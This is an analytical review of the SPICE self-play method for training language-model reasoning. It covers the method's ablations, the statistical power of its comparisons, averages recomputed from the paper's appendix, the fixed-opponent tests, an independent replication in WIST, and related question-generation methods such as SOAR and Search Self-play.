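Comparing SPICE with rival methods can't show why it does better, because the methods differ in many ways. Liu's team therefore used Qwen3-4B-Base to run five ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see what it contributes. The team concluded that every part they tested helps, but the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. The clearest result is that the subject of the documents affects what the model gets better at. Having documents at all plausibly helps, but the evidence is a single pair of runs. The reported advantage of mixing two kinds of document and two kinds of question comes from averages that don't match the scores in the paper's appendix.

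### Removing the documents

The ablation most relevant to the paper's central claim removes the corpus, so the Challenger has to invent its questions and answers. The model trained with documents averaged 43.9% over the eleven tests, compared with 40.7% for the one trained without them. Liu's project page, *SPICE*, concludes that grounding is the "load-bearing ingredient".

The untrained model scored 35.8%, so training without documents still raised the score by 4.9 points, about 60% of SPICE's 8.1-point improvement. That result is level with Absolute Zero and slightly ahead of R-Zero, two other ungrounded self-play methods, on the same base model.

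The 43.9% is one percentage point below the 44.9% in the main results. Liu says on the project page that the lower figure comes from "controlled ablation runs", and that the full version adds mixed question formats and SPICE's own Challenger reward. If so, the comparison measured the effect of documents in a simpler version of SPICE. Liu doesn't specify there which question format and reward the simpler version used.

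Without the documents, the Challenger loses at least three things: an outside source for its reference answers, information that the Reasoner may lack, and a steady supply of new topics. The 3.2-point drop doesn't show which loss mattered. One test would be to give the Challenger only a list of topics from the documents, which would restore the variety without the facts. Another would be to let it read the documents but mark the Reasoner against the majority vote of the Reasoner's own answers, which would keep the topics but remove the grounded answers.

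*Survive or Collapse* (2026) used a design that makes the effects of each part easier to separate. Its models wrote small programs and predicted their output, while the researchers independently varied the question writer's reward, the solver's reward and the filter on the training data. They found that giving the question writer access to verified answers made training collapse faster if the solver's reward still came from the model itself.

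In SPADE, the successor project, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model that writes games as computer programs. Its average on eight tests rose from 50.2% to 58.3% with documents, but only to 53.5% without them. The games written without documents were also nearly all alike. By the team's measure of variety, every hundred contained the equivalent of about four distinct games, compared with 68 with documents. At one stage, the model without documents produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row.

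Each SPADE game includes code that checks the player's answer, so SPADE did not need documents to supply correct answers. The documents probably helped mainly by adding variety, which may also account for much of SPICE's 3.2 points. That would support using a corpus, but it would be weak evidence that the corpus prevents hallucination amplification. SPADE's memory of earlier games also mattered about as much as its documents. Removing the memory lowered the average to 53.2%, slightly more than removing the documents did.

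### Whether 3.2 points could be chance

Liu's team reported no repeated runs for the ablations either. Switching off random sampling during the tests doesn't make up for this, because training also involves chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and kept the test fixed. The variation between training runs was about twice the error bar usually quoted for a test score.

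Estimates of how much scores vary between training runs differ widely across similar experiments. *CompassPlay* repeated both Absolute Zero's training and its own three times on a seven-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation of the average over five mathematical tests was 1.1 points for Absolute Zero and 2.9 for CompassPlay, even though each run's score was already an average over eleven late checkpoints. *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model five times on each of several selections of mathematics problems, and the standard deviation on MATH-500 ranged from 1.3 to 3.9 points, depending on the selection. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points in its own experiments and calculated that proving a three-point gain would take 44 runs of each version.

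The same kind of calculation applies to SPICE's gap. The last column gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.2 points at the usual 5% significance level.

| Standard deviation between runs | Gap divided by the standard deviation of a difference | Runs needed per version |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 2.9 | 0.8 | 13 |
| 5.0 | 0.5 | 39 |

SPICE's average covers eleven tests, so it should vary less than an average over five, and the top row may be the most accurate. Even in that case, two runs would be too few to estimate the spread.

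The 3.2-point gap is still evidence for corpus grounding, because it is in the direction the team predicted and SPADE found a similar effect with a larger model and a different kind of task. But the experiment covers only one small model, and a true benefit of one point or five could easily have produced the same pair of scores. The result also doesn't show which of the two faults the documents address.

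### Which documents and which questions

Two further ablations keep the corpus but restrict the Challenger. One gives it only the general documents from NaturalReasoning or only the mathematical ones from Nemotron-CC-Math. The other lets it write only multiple-choice questions or only free-form ones. Liu's team reported that full SPICE, which uses both kinds of document and both formats, had the highest overall average in each comparison.

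The appendix gives all eleven test scores for each version, so anyone can check the averages. Recalculating them changes the result.

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning | Overall | Overall, as printed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full SPICE | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| General documents only | 44.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Mathematical documents only | 53.6 | 29.8 | 45.0 | 43.2 |
| Multiple-choice only | 46.9 | 36.0 | 43.0 | 42.0 |
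| Free-form only | 52.7 | 31.8 | 45.1 | 43.7 |

By these figures, mathematical documents alone and free-form questions alone do as well as full SPICE. The claimed overall advantage of mixing disappears.

The discrepancy could come from a mistake in the printed averages or in some of the individual scores. Two of the AMC scores in the format comparison, 61.0% and 54.5%, are also puzzling because they would mean 24.4 and 21.8 correct answers on a 40-question test. They may be averages over repeated attempts. The project page, last updated in June 2026, repeats the printed averages for the two formats, and the Hugging Face page for *SPICE* shows no correction.

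There is still a reasonable case for mixing the two kinds of documents, because the half-and-half corpus kept more than half of each kind's advantage over the other. It kept about two thirds of the mathematical documents' advantage in mathematics and about 70% of the general documents' advantage in general reasoning.

The overall average also gives mathematics more weight, because seven of the eleven tests are in mathematics. If mathematics and general reasoning counted equally, full SPICE would score 42.8, ahead of free-form questions alone at 42.2 and mathematical documents alone at 41.7. These leads are small enough to be due to chance, so the choice between the versions depends mostly on what the model is for.

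The effect of the documents' subject is much harder to attribute to chance alone. The model trained on mathematical documents scored higher than the one trained on general documents on all seven mathematical tests, by an average of 9.2 points, and lower on all four other tests, by an average of 7.2 points.

This result also complicates the claim that SPICE teaches reasoning that carries over between subjects. Training on mathematical documents raised the untrained model's mathematical average by 13.3 points but its general reasoning average by only 2.0. General documents raised general reasoning by 9.2 points and mathematics by 4.1. Some ability carried over, but most of the improvement was in the subject of the documents. Full SPICE may improve across subjects mainly because its corpus covers them.

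Question format shows a similar pattern. Free-form practice gave higher scores on six of the seven mathematical tests, all except AMC, while multiple-choice practice gave higher scores on all four general tests. The largest gap on the general tests was 7.6 points, on GPQA-Diamond. That test is multiple-choice, so some of the gap could come from practice with answer options, as in the main benchmark comparison.

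The ablations of document type and question format probably overlap. In full SPICE, the Challenger chooses a format to suit each document, so changing the documents may also change the proportion of multiple-choice questions. The results for general documents do resemble those for multiple-choice questions, and the results for mathematical documents resemble those for free-form questions. Varying the documents while keeping the format fixed would show how much of the effect comes from their subject matter.

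### The Challenger's reward

The reward ablation compares SPICE's formula with three others. If p is the Reasoner's pass rate, the alternatives are:

- **Absolute Zero:** 1 − p, or zero if all the answers are correct or all are wrong.
- **Threshold:** 1 for any mixture of correct and wrong answers, and zero otherwise.
- **R-Zero:** 1 − 2|p − 0.5|.

The next table shows what each formula gives the Challenger for a question with eight sampled answers, along with the trained model's overall score.

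| Reward | 1 correct | 2 correct | 4 correct | 6 correct | 7 correct | Overall score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Absolute Zero | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 40.7 |
| Threshold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 41.4 |
| R-Zero | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 43.6 |
| SPICE | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 44.9 |

The overall averages here agree with the appendix, but the paper's mathematics averages for the three rival rewards are 0.7 to 1.8 points too high. This makes SPICE's lead in mathematics look smaller than the individual scores imply.

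Absolute Zero's formula favors the hardest questions that the solver sometimes gets right. That makes sense when a Python interpreter supplies the answers, because even a hard puzzle has a correct solution. In SPICE, when only one attempt in eight matches the reference answer, the cause may be an unclear question or a wrong reference answer rather than difficulty. The formula would therefore probably work worse with documents.

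However, the reported score may not test that expectation. The scores for Absolute Zero's reward are identical on all eleven tests to those of the separate Absolute Zero baseline, which used no documents and a different training recipe. Two separate runs would be very unlikely to match so closely, so the table may reuse the baseline's scores. Neither the paper nor the project page explains the match. If the scores are reused, the 4.2-point difference is between two whole systems and can't show the effect of the reward alone.

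The threshold reward is a better comparison because it excludes questions that give the Reasoner nothing to learn from but rewards the rest equally. SPICE's reward beat it on all eleven tests and by 3.5 points overall. This supports favoring questions of middling difficulty, though each reward was again run only once, and the eleven results are not independent because they come from the same two models.

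The evidence that SPICE's exact formula is better than R-Zero's is weaker. Liu argues that SPICE's reward "captures the full spread" of the Reasoner's answers, whereas R-Zero's measures agreement with the most common one. But SPICE marks each answer right or wrong and calculates the variance of those marks, so eight identical wrong answers and eight different wrong answers both have a variance of zero.

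The paper describes R-Zero's rule in terms of agreement but plots it against the pass rate. If the ablation used the pass rate, the two formulas rank questions in the same order and differ only in the size of the rewards. The paper says SPICE's curve provides better gradient signals near the best pass rate. But training uses the value of the reward, not the slope of this curve, and SPICE's curve is flatter there. Going from three correct answers to four adds 0.01 to SPICE's reward and 0.25 to R-Zero's. With so little reason to expect a difference, the 1.3-point lead could well be chance.

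### Training the Challenger

The remaining ablation trains the Reasoner as usual but keeps the Challenger fixed. The model improved less than when both roles trained. The project page describes training the Challenger as "clearly" better but gives no final score for the fixed version, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

*CompassPlay* ran a related test on Absolute Zero's programming tasks. It stopped rewarding the question writer, although the writer still changed because it shared parameters with the solver. Average accuracy on coding tests was 55.0% without a reward for the writer and 56.9% with Absolute Zero's reward. On mathematical tests, it was 48.0% without the reward and 47.7% with it. Rewarding the writer seems to have helped a little in coding and not at all in mathematics, though the version without the reward was run only once.

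SPADE's results much more strongly favor training the question writer. Liu and colleagues caution that their main test of this also removed the memory of earlier games, but they tested another version that lost only the memory. Between these two versions, neither of which had memory, the model averaged 53.2% when it trained as a game designer and 40.5% when it did not.

That 12.7-point gap probably overstates the usual benefit, because the version without designer training got worse, finishing almost ten points below the untrained model. Training on a fixed collection of games written by OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.5 model gave an average of 53.0%, almost the same as the trained designer without memory. In SPICE, the fixed 32-billion-parameter writer came within two points of the full method on this base model. Training the Challenger therefore looks most useful when the alternative is a small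 model that writes poor questions, and less important when a capable writer is available.

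## What the training runs show

If training the Challenger is worthwhile, its questions should get harder as the Reasoner gets better at answering them. The pass rate during training can't show whether this happens, because the Challenger's reward pulls it toward one half, and it could stay there whether both roles improve or neither does. *DecoEvo* (2026) describes the same problem with its own method, which improves a solver alongside a model that writes the marking criteria. A score can rise because the solver got better or because the criteria got easier.

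Freezing one side removes that ambiguity and can reveal progress that is hidden in normal training. In *INFUSER*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to write questions from documents, but rewarded it for questions likely to improve the solver on a target set. During normal training the reward fell to almost zero within about 20 iterations, as if the question writer had learned nothing. When they froze the solver and used one fixed batch of documents, a measure of the questions' expected benefit to the solver nearly doubled. The writer could learn, but in normal training the questions that would help the solver kept changing.

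### The fixed-opponent test

Liu's team tested SPICE using checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from steps 200 to 640. The step-200 Reasoner answered questions written by later Challengers, and later Reasoners answered questions written by the step-200 Challenger. Both comparisons used 128 documents.

| Pass rate | Step-200 Reasoner | Step-640 Reasoner |
|---|---:|---:|
| Step-200 Challenger | 55% | 85% |
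| Step-640 Challenger | 35% | not reported |

These differences are too large to be explained by chance in the selection of questions. If each document supplied one question, the standard error of each difference would be about five or six points. However, all the checkpoints may come from a single training run, so the differences could change in another run.

Liu's project page, *SPICE*, concludes that neither role "is running away from the other", but the table omits a number needed to check this, the final Reasoner's pass rate on the final Challenger's questions. It can be estimated by assuming that training in each role multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a factor that doesn't depend on the opponent. Later Challengers cut the odds from 55:45 to 35:65, a factor of 0.44, while later Reasoners raise them from 55:45 to 85:15, a factor of 4.6. Together, these factors give a pass rate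 of about 71%, so the Reasoner would be pulling ahead. A question with that pass rate would still earn the Challenger a reward of about 0.9, leaving it little incentive to write harder ones. The assumption is crude, but Liu's team could replace the estimate with a measurement by testing the final roles against each other.

### What the 85% measures

The step-200 model wrote both the questions and the reference answers for the test on which the pass rate rose from 55% to 85%. The 85% is therefore the share of the later Reasoner's answers that agree with those of an earlier version of the same model. VentureBeat described the rise as a pass rate on "a fixed set of problems", which makes it sound like a benchmark result.

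The later Reasoner had also practiced on similar questions. The paper doesn't say whether the 128 documents were kept out of training. If they came from the training corpus, SPICE would have drawn each one almost three more times, on average, between steps 200 and 640. Some of the 30-point gain could come from familiarity with those documents or with the Challenger's style. No model's average on the outside benchmarks rose by more than 11.9 points, even compared with its score before training.

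The 85% gives some indirect evidence about the reference answers. A correct answer can match only a correct reference answer, so either most of the step-200 reference answers were right or the Reasoner had learned to repeat the Challenger's mistakes. The first explanation seems more likely for most questions, but it doesn't show whether the reference answers to the harder, later questions were right.

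A fixed Challenger also stops being useful once the Reasoner has mastered its questions. In *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to find answers with a search engine, the solver's reward quickly leveled off near 0.9 when the question writer was fixed. At 85%, SPICE's Reasoner may have been close to the same limit, which would leave this test little room to measure further progress.

### Harder questions or worse ones

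The fall from 55% to 35% is harder to interpret than the rise because ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers also lower the pass rate. Chen and colleagues make this criticism of SPICE's reward, and freezing the Reasoner doesn't resolve it.

A change in question format could also lower the pass rate. If the step-200 Reasoner could work out 40% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 55% on four-option questions, because a quarter of its guesses would be right. On equally difficult free-form questions, it would score about 40%. A Challenger that switched from four-option to free-form questions could therefore produce three quarters of the observed drop without writing harder questions. The paper doesn't report pass rates by format.

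R-Zero's questions deteriorated badly during training. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to judge 200 questions from each of five rounds, and the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. Only 27.6% of the questions that R-Zero's filter kept in the fifth round were valid, so selecting for partial agreement had made the problem worse. The invalid questions also hurt results. Repairing the 507 invalid questions in a training set of 1,273 raised the final mathematical average from 46.5 to 49.9. SPICE's documents and detailed prompts may prevent much of this, but its pass rates can't confirm that they do.

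The evidence is clearer for Absolute Zero because a Python interpreter supplies its answers, so wrong reference answers can't make its questions look harder than they are. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* gave two fixed solvers 800 questions from different stages of training. The later questions were harder for them and drew longer responses.

SPICE has no interpreter to check its questions, but a much stronger model could partly check them. A strong model should answer a sound but difficult question correctly more often than a weak one, while both should usually fail if the question is broken. Chen's team gave questions from four stages of INFUSER's training to GPT-5.4 and to the untrained Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.4's lead in accuracy grew from 5.0 points at the start to 11.9 at iteration 30 and 13.6 at iteration 90. Both models' accuracy fell over the first 30 iterations, as it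 would if the questions were getting harder, and the growing gap suggests that most of the added difficulty was genuine rather than the result of broken questions.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to write harder questions from documents without ruining them. But INFUSER rewards its question writer for usefulness, whereas SPICE rewards a middling pass rate, so SPICE needs its own test. That test is more urgent because *CasePlay* rated nearly a third of SPICE's medical questions as low quality, even at the ideal pass rate. Liu's team could run it without retraining by giving questions from the saved checkpoints to a stronger model.

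### The eclipse question

The SPICE paper illustrates harder questions with two that the Challenger wrote from the same passage about the scale of the solar system. The passage gives the diameters of the Sun (1,391,000 km) and the Moon (3,475 km) and the distance from Earth to the Sun (149,600,000 km). It also explains that the Moon must appear the same size as the Sun for an eclipse.

At step 50, the Challenger wrote a question asking for the Moon's diameter. At step 480, it wrote a problem about a fictional alien planet whose moon is 3,475 km across and orbits at a distance of 374,000 km. The planet's star is as wide as the Sun, and the moon produces perfect eclipses. The Reasoner has to calculate the distance from the planet to the star.

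Two objects appear the same size when the ratio of diameter to distance is the same for both. If d is the distance to the star, then

3,475 / 374,000 = 1,391,000 / d

d = 1,391,000 × 374,000 / 3,475 ≈ 149,707,600 km.

The closest of the four options is 149,600,000 km, which is the reference answer. The others are 74,800,000, 374,000,000 and 1,391,000,000 km.

The paper also includes two responses to this question. An early Reasoner guessed that the star was 1,000 times as far away as the moon and chose 374,000,000 km. A late Reasoner set up the correct proportion, calculated a distance of 149,708,489 km and chose the nearest option. The calculated distance is about 860 km too high, but the response counts as correct because the reward depends only on the chosen option.

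That option is also the well-known distance from Earth to the Sun. The question mentions the Sun and uses the Moon's real diameter, so a model could recognize the setting and choose the distance from memory. The figure in the printed response was probably calculated, because it is much closer to the exact result than to the textbook distance. But training would reward a remembered answer just as much. The paper says the change in the responses shows authentic reasoning and not mere memorization, but this question is a poor test of that.

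The Challenger probably built the question backward from the answer. For a star 149,600,000 km away, the moon would have to orbit at about 373,700 km, which rounds to the 374,000 km in the question. This is a clever way to write a multi-step problem whose answer appears in the document. Its weakness is that the answer from a well-known document may be a familiar number, which a model can recall without solving the problem. If the alien star were twice as wide as the Sun, the answer would be about 299 million km, and remembering the Earth–Sun distance would not be enough.

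The eclipse question takes more reasoning than looking up the Moon's diameter. But the researchers chose this pair, and the Challenger's prompt had told it from the start to avoid questions that a single stated fact could answer, so some of the change may come from the Challenger following its prompt better rather than adapting to a stronger Reasoner. The step-50 question also comes from before the period that the fixed-opponent test covers. A random sample of questions from steps 200 and 640 would be better evidence of what lowered the pass rate.

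### How long is "sustained"?

Over 640 iterations, SPICE made about 82,000 random draws from its 20,000 documents. About 72% of the documents would have come up at least once by step 200, and about 98% by the end. Much of the later training therefore reused documents, and the Reasoner kept improving. This is evidence that SPICE can get more than one useful question from a document.

A run in which scores never level off can't support Liu's further claim that the corpus, rather than the training loop, limits improvement. To test that, the researchers would have to train on collections of different sizes until scores stopped rising, then check whether the larger collections allowed more improvement.

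Some evidence suggests that the Challenger can stop finding new material for questions while the documents still contain some. When *CasePlay* ran SPICE on medical case reports, the share of the source text covered by its questions soon leveled off at 33%. Later questions mostly covered the same material as earlier ones. CasePlay's own method, which assigns the question writer a particular point in each report, reached 42%. The paper was promoting a rival to SPICE, and many sentences in a case report don't merit a question. But the higher figure shows that usable text remained, so the 33% limit came from SPICE's training loop. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) found that coverage similarly rose quickly and then leveled off in every collection and model size it tested.

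Whether saturation appears can also depend on how long training runs. *Tool-R0* (2026), which uses self-play to teach models to use software tools, extended training to five iterations. Its smaller models typically peaked around the third iteration, while its three-billion-parameter model was still improving at the end. If training had stopped after two iterations, none of the models would have shown saturation.

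Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found a problem that took much longer to appear. Their models wrote and proved theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. In one version, the question writer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded. After about four million outputs, this writer began producing many more problems that the solver could learn from, but the problems had become needlessly complicated. More than 80% required proving that at least one of several statements was true, compared with under 10% of the target problems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

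Bailey's team estimated that the solver would eventually solve 65.5% of the target problems, slightly less than the 67.1% estimated when another model also scored the questions for relevance and clarity. Even so, the case shows that a question writer can look increasingly successful when judged by pass rate while its questions become less useful, even when every proof is checked. The team lists SPICE among the methods that reward questions by pass rate alone, although the team's own reward favored harder problems than SPICE's does.

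It is unclear whether SPICE trained long enough to encounter this problem. It went through its documents about four times, while Bailey's team went through their target problems more than 230 times. But if all of SPICE's questions were valid, its Reasoner would have written about 5.2 million answers. The SPICE paper doesn't report how the length or structure of the questions changed.

Bailey's team also shows how to estimate a ceiling from a longer record. They tracked the share of a fixed set of problems that the solver had solved at least once, then fitted the curve

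R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the number of generated outputs, R₀ is the starting share, A is the estimated ceiling, C_mid marks the middle of the rise, and B controls its steepness. When the team randomly removed half the data points, the estimated ceiling varied by 1.1%, so they treated smaller differences cautiously. The measure can't fall, because a problem counts as solved even if the model later forgets how to solve it. A longer SPICE record would therefore also need current scores on outside tests, from several training runs that continue well after the gains begin to slow. Regularly sampling the questions and checking their reference answers would show whether the Challenger was still writing useful problems.

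## What other teams found

No team seems to have published a longer SPICE run, but one has repeated much of the benchmark comparison. Li and colleagues, from Harbin Institute of Technology and two Shanghai laboratories, rebuilt SPICE as a baseline for their own method, WIST. They presented the work at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2026. SPICE again improved all four base models and beat R-Zero on each, but by much less than in Meta's paper.

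### A smaller lead over R-Zero

The table gives averages over the same eleven tests, in percent. The original paper did not include Qwen3-14B.

| Base model | Untrained | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST | SPICE's lead over R-Zero | Lead in the original paper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.1 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.1 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 13.2 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
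| OctoThinker-8B | 22.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.2 | 47.5 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 1.1 | – |

On the two smaller Qwen models, SPICE's lead shrank mainly because it scored about three points lower than in the original paper. On OctoThinker-3B, SPICE's average matched the original paper's to one decimal place, but R-Zero's was 2.2 points higher than in that paper.

Liu's team had not released SPICE's code, so Li's team reconstructed the method from the paper. They ran R-Zero from its official code, so any misreading of the SPICE paper would have hurt only SPICE's results. Their version of SPICE used 20,000 documents from Nemotron-CC-Math, without the general half of the original corpus, and trained for 50 iterations instead of 640.

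The missing general documents probably explain part of the change, since in Liu's own ablation, mathematical documents alone did little for general reasoning. SPICE's advantage had looked most secure in that area. In this comparison, it led R-Zero in general reasoning by 5.5 points on OctoThinker-3B and 1.2 on Qwen3-4B, but the two methods scored within half a point of each other on the three larger models.

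The mathematics results are harder to reconcile. In the original experiments, Qwen3-4B trained only on mathematical documents averaged 53.6 on the mathematical tests, 8.6 points above R-Zero. In the re-run, the same model trained on the same kind of documents beat R-Zero by only 1.1 points.

Shorter training may be the reason, but the two runs are hard to compare because SPICE's batch size of 128 is ambiguous. If it counts documents, the original run was nearly 13 times as long. If it counts outputs, the original run used 81,920 outputs, and the re-run could have used up to 102,400. The re-run drew only about 6,400 times from its 20,000 documents, so it can't show whether improvement lasts once documents start to repeat.

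Li's team had an interest in showing that WIST beats SPICE, but also that it beats R-Zero, so that interest doesn't explain why SPICE's lead over R-Zero shrank. Across the 44 comparisons on the original four models, SPICE scored higher than R-Zero in 33 and lower in 11, with no ties. The original paper has at least eight ties between the two methods, probably because of something in its evaluation. SPICE's improvement over an untrained model looks reproducible. Its advantage over R-Zero is probably real too, but may be closer to one point than to the original average of almost four.

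In the re-run, SPICE's gain over the untrained Qwen models also shrank as the models got larger, from 8.5 points at four billion parameters to 3.9 at eight billion and 2.4 at 14 billion. The larger models may have had fewer easy points left to gain. The untrained Qwen3-14B already scored 93.7% on GSM8K, compared with 75.9% for Qwen3-4B. Nobody appears to have published a run of SPICE on a model with more than 14 billion parameters.

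### Searching for documents by topic

WIST searches the web for documents instead of using a fixed collection. It starts with only the name of a subject and builds a tree of topics as it trains. Under "Mathematics", the model might propose calculus, then differential equations, then one technique for solving them. WIST compares each proposed branch with Wikipedia titles and rejects it if nothing matches closely, which makes it harder for the model to invent a field. WIST doesn't check the most specific topics, which it uses as search queries.

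A program then discards pages that come from blocked sites or have unrelated titles, strips out menus and advertisements, and passes the remaining text to the Challenger. The block list is partly meant to keep out pages that contain benchmark questions. When Li's team extracted the text but skipped the other filters, the average score fell by 0.5 to 1.7 points, depending on the model.

WIST chooses topics based on how recent questions on each one turned out. A question counts as a success for its topic if three, four or five of the eight sampled answers are correct, and WIST keeps the last five results for each topic. Suppose four of the last five questions on differential equations succeeded, but only one of the last five on matrices. WIST draws a random score for each topic, from distributions with averages of 5/7 and 2/7, and explores the topic with the higher score, which will usually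 be differential equations. The distribution for an untried topic has an average of 1/2 and a wide spread, so WIST still explores untried topics fairly often.

This is close to the proactive information seeking that Wei Liu's team calls for in a self-training loop, but the benefit was modest. On Qwen3-4B, WIST averaged 41.9 when it chose topics at random, level with SPICE, and 43.1 when it chose them by their record. About two thirds of that difference came from one small test, AMC, where the score rose from 51.1% to 60.0%. AMC also accounted for two thirds of WIST's lead over SPICE on this model and nearly 90% of its lead on Qwen3-14B.

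Li's team also gave Qwen3-4B a topic tree built by the stronger Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-4B averaged 42.5, slightly lower than with its own tree. The team suggests that the stronger model's topics were often too hard for Qwen3-4B to learn from. Liu gives a similar explanation for why SPICE beat a larger, fixed question writer.

### Medicine and physics

The same team tested the methods in medicine, where a model needs many facts as well as sound reasoning. They trained the SPICE model on a collection based on PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The table gives average scores on three medical exams.

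| Base model | Untrained | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.9 | 35.9 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2 | 45.1 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.1 | 53.2 | 56.3 | 59.1 |

SPICE beat R-Zero by 8.0 points on the eight-billion-parameter model and 3.1 on the largest. This is the best independent evidence that documents help most in fact-heavy subjects, as Liu's argument implies. However, Li's team describe no medical version of R-Zero, whose standard prompt is for mathematics problems, so SPICE may have scored higher because it was trained on the right subject. They also report the best checkpoint from each run, which tends to overstate every method's performance. The Qwen3-4B results are also odd, because R-Zero's scores are identical to the untrained model's on two of the three exams.

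In physics, WIST raised Qwen3-4B's score on PHYBench from 4.7 to 10.0 out of 100. This test gives partial credit for formulas that resemble the correct one. The comparison was unfair to SPICE, because Li's team had no similar physics corpus and ran SPICE on mathematical documents instead. Searching the web has a practical advantage in such cases, since SPICE can't start until someone has assembled a corpus.

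### Whether the answers have to be true

WIST uses the same reward as SPICE, so its reward misses the same problems. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, Meta FAIR and New York University, instead rewarded the question writer for the progress its questions produced. It also found that even questions with wrong answers can be useful.

Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, a teacher and a student. The team collected competition problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, which left ordinary RLVR with almost nothing to reward. Training then repeats a cycle:

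1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 questions with answers. It sees neither the hard problems nor any document.
2. Four copies of the student train briefly on each set.
3. The trained students attempt a sample of the hard problems, and the teacher's reward is their average rise in accuracy.
4. When recent rewards average more than one percentage point, an improved student becomes the new starting point.

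The team kept the questions that had led to these promotions and used them, along with the hard problems, to train a new student. They tested it on other hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and measured how often at least one of 32 attempts was correct. Training on hard problems alone gave 9.6%, and adding the teacher's questions raised this by 9.3 points. Sampling four times as many answers to the hard problems added only 2.8 points.

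Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged 63% of the promoted questions to be well posed, but only 32.8% to have fully correct answers. For comparison, Sundaram's team trained other teachers with a reward based on the student's pass rate. These teachers' answers were correct 55% of the time, but their questions helped less and were far more repetitive. By the team's measure of variety, 128 of their questions were equivalent to about 11 distinct ones, compared with 28 for the promoted questions. The team concludes that coherent and varied questions matter more than correct answers for a model stuck on hard problems.

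If the same is true of SPICE, varied and coherent questions may matter more than true reference answers, which would fit SPADE's ablation and the repair of R-Zero's questions. But SOAR still depends on true answers, because its teacher earns reward only through hard problems with known solutions. A set of questions whose false answers harmed the student would tend to earn less, so the false answers that survived this filter were probably fairly harmless, whereas SPICE has no such filter.

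The students' exposure to false answers was also short. On MATH, they trained on the teacher's questions for 64 steps before switching to real problems, whereas the collapse that Shafayat's team recorded took hundreds of steps. SOAR also gave students a small reward for putting any answer in a box, so even a question with a false answer could teach them to box their answers. That practice can't explain the whole benefit, because questions from an untrained teacher offered it too and gave less reliable results.

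The two kinds of teacher differed in variety as well as correctness, so a cleaner test would keep the same questions and correct the answers. How much a correct answer matters probably also depends on the subject. A student may learn something from attempting a coherent algebra problem even if the recorded answer is wrong, but a question about the date of a treaty teaches little besides its answer.

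The study is only limited evidence against SPICE's own reward. Sundaram and colleagues describe the alternative reward as favoring a pass rate of about 50%, but the formula in their paper is Absolute Zero's, which favors the hardest questions that the student sometimes solves. The teachers trained with this reward also had no documents to keep their questions varied. Still, one of the three wrote questions that led to little or no progress on any test set, which shows that a pass-rate reward can fail badly.

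SOAR's teacher learned to write useful questions, but after training it was no better than the base model at solving the hard problems. SPICE uses one model as both Challenger and Reasoner, so this result is a reason not to assume that practice as Challenger makes the model a better Reasoner.

Measuring progress directly takes a lot of compute. Each SOAR run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, even with a small model, because every reward required training several students. SPICE gets its reward from answers that the Reasoner produces anyway.

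### Checking a question against its source

Other teams have tried to make the answers more reliable. *Search Self-play*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, reverses SPICE's order of work. The model receives an answer, such as a person's name, from a prepared list, then searches for facts about it and writes a question that leads to it. The model doesn't choose the answer, so it can't get it wrong, but it can still write a question that the answer doesn't fit.

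To catch such questions, the model first attempts each one with the question writer's search results in its prompt, mixed with some unrelated documents. If it can't reach the preset answer, the system discards the question. Otherwise the solver receives the question alone and must run its own searches. The question writer's reward is 1 − p, where p is the solver's pass rate, so without this check the question writer could get the maximum reward by writing impossible questions. The researchers reported improvements across a range of search benchmarks, both for models new to this kind of training and for models that had already had some.

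SPICE could use the same check by having the model answer each question with the passage visible and dropping the question if the model's answer differs from the reference answer. This would catch many copying errors and questions that don't fit their answers, but it would catch fewer errors in answers that the Challenger has to derive. The tank question contains all the numbers it needs, so seeing the passage wouldn't help. A model that habitually adds the two flow rates would repeat its wrong answer of 24 minutes, and the question would pass the check.

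The approach that makes answers reliable in *Search Self-play* also narrows its choice of questions. *SearchMaster* (2026), a later system for training search agents, argues that the prepared list prevents open-ended exploration. It also argues that a solver's success rate is a crude measure of difficulty, because it doesn't distinguish questions that need real investigation from those that need only a shallow lookup.

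Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, also used questions written from documents, but let the solver read the documents. They wanted to improve reasoning over long texts, so SPELL rejects questions that the model can answer without the documents, which are the kind SPICE uses. The solver also sees documents that the question writer did not, so it has to find the relevant ones.

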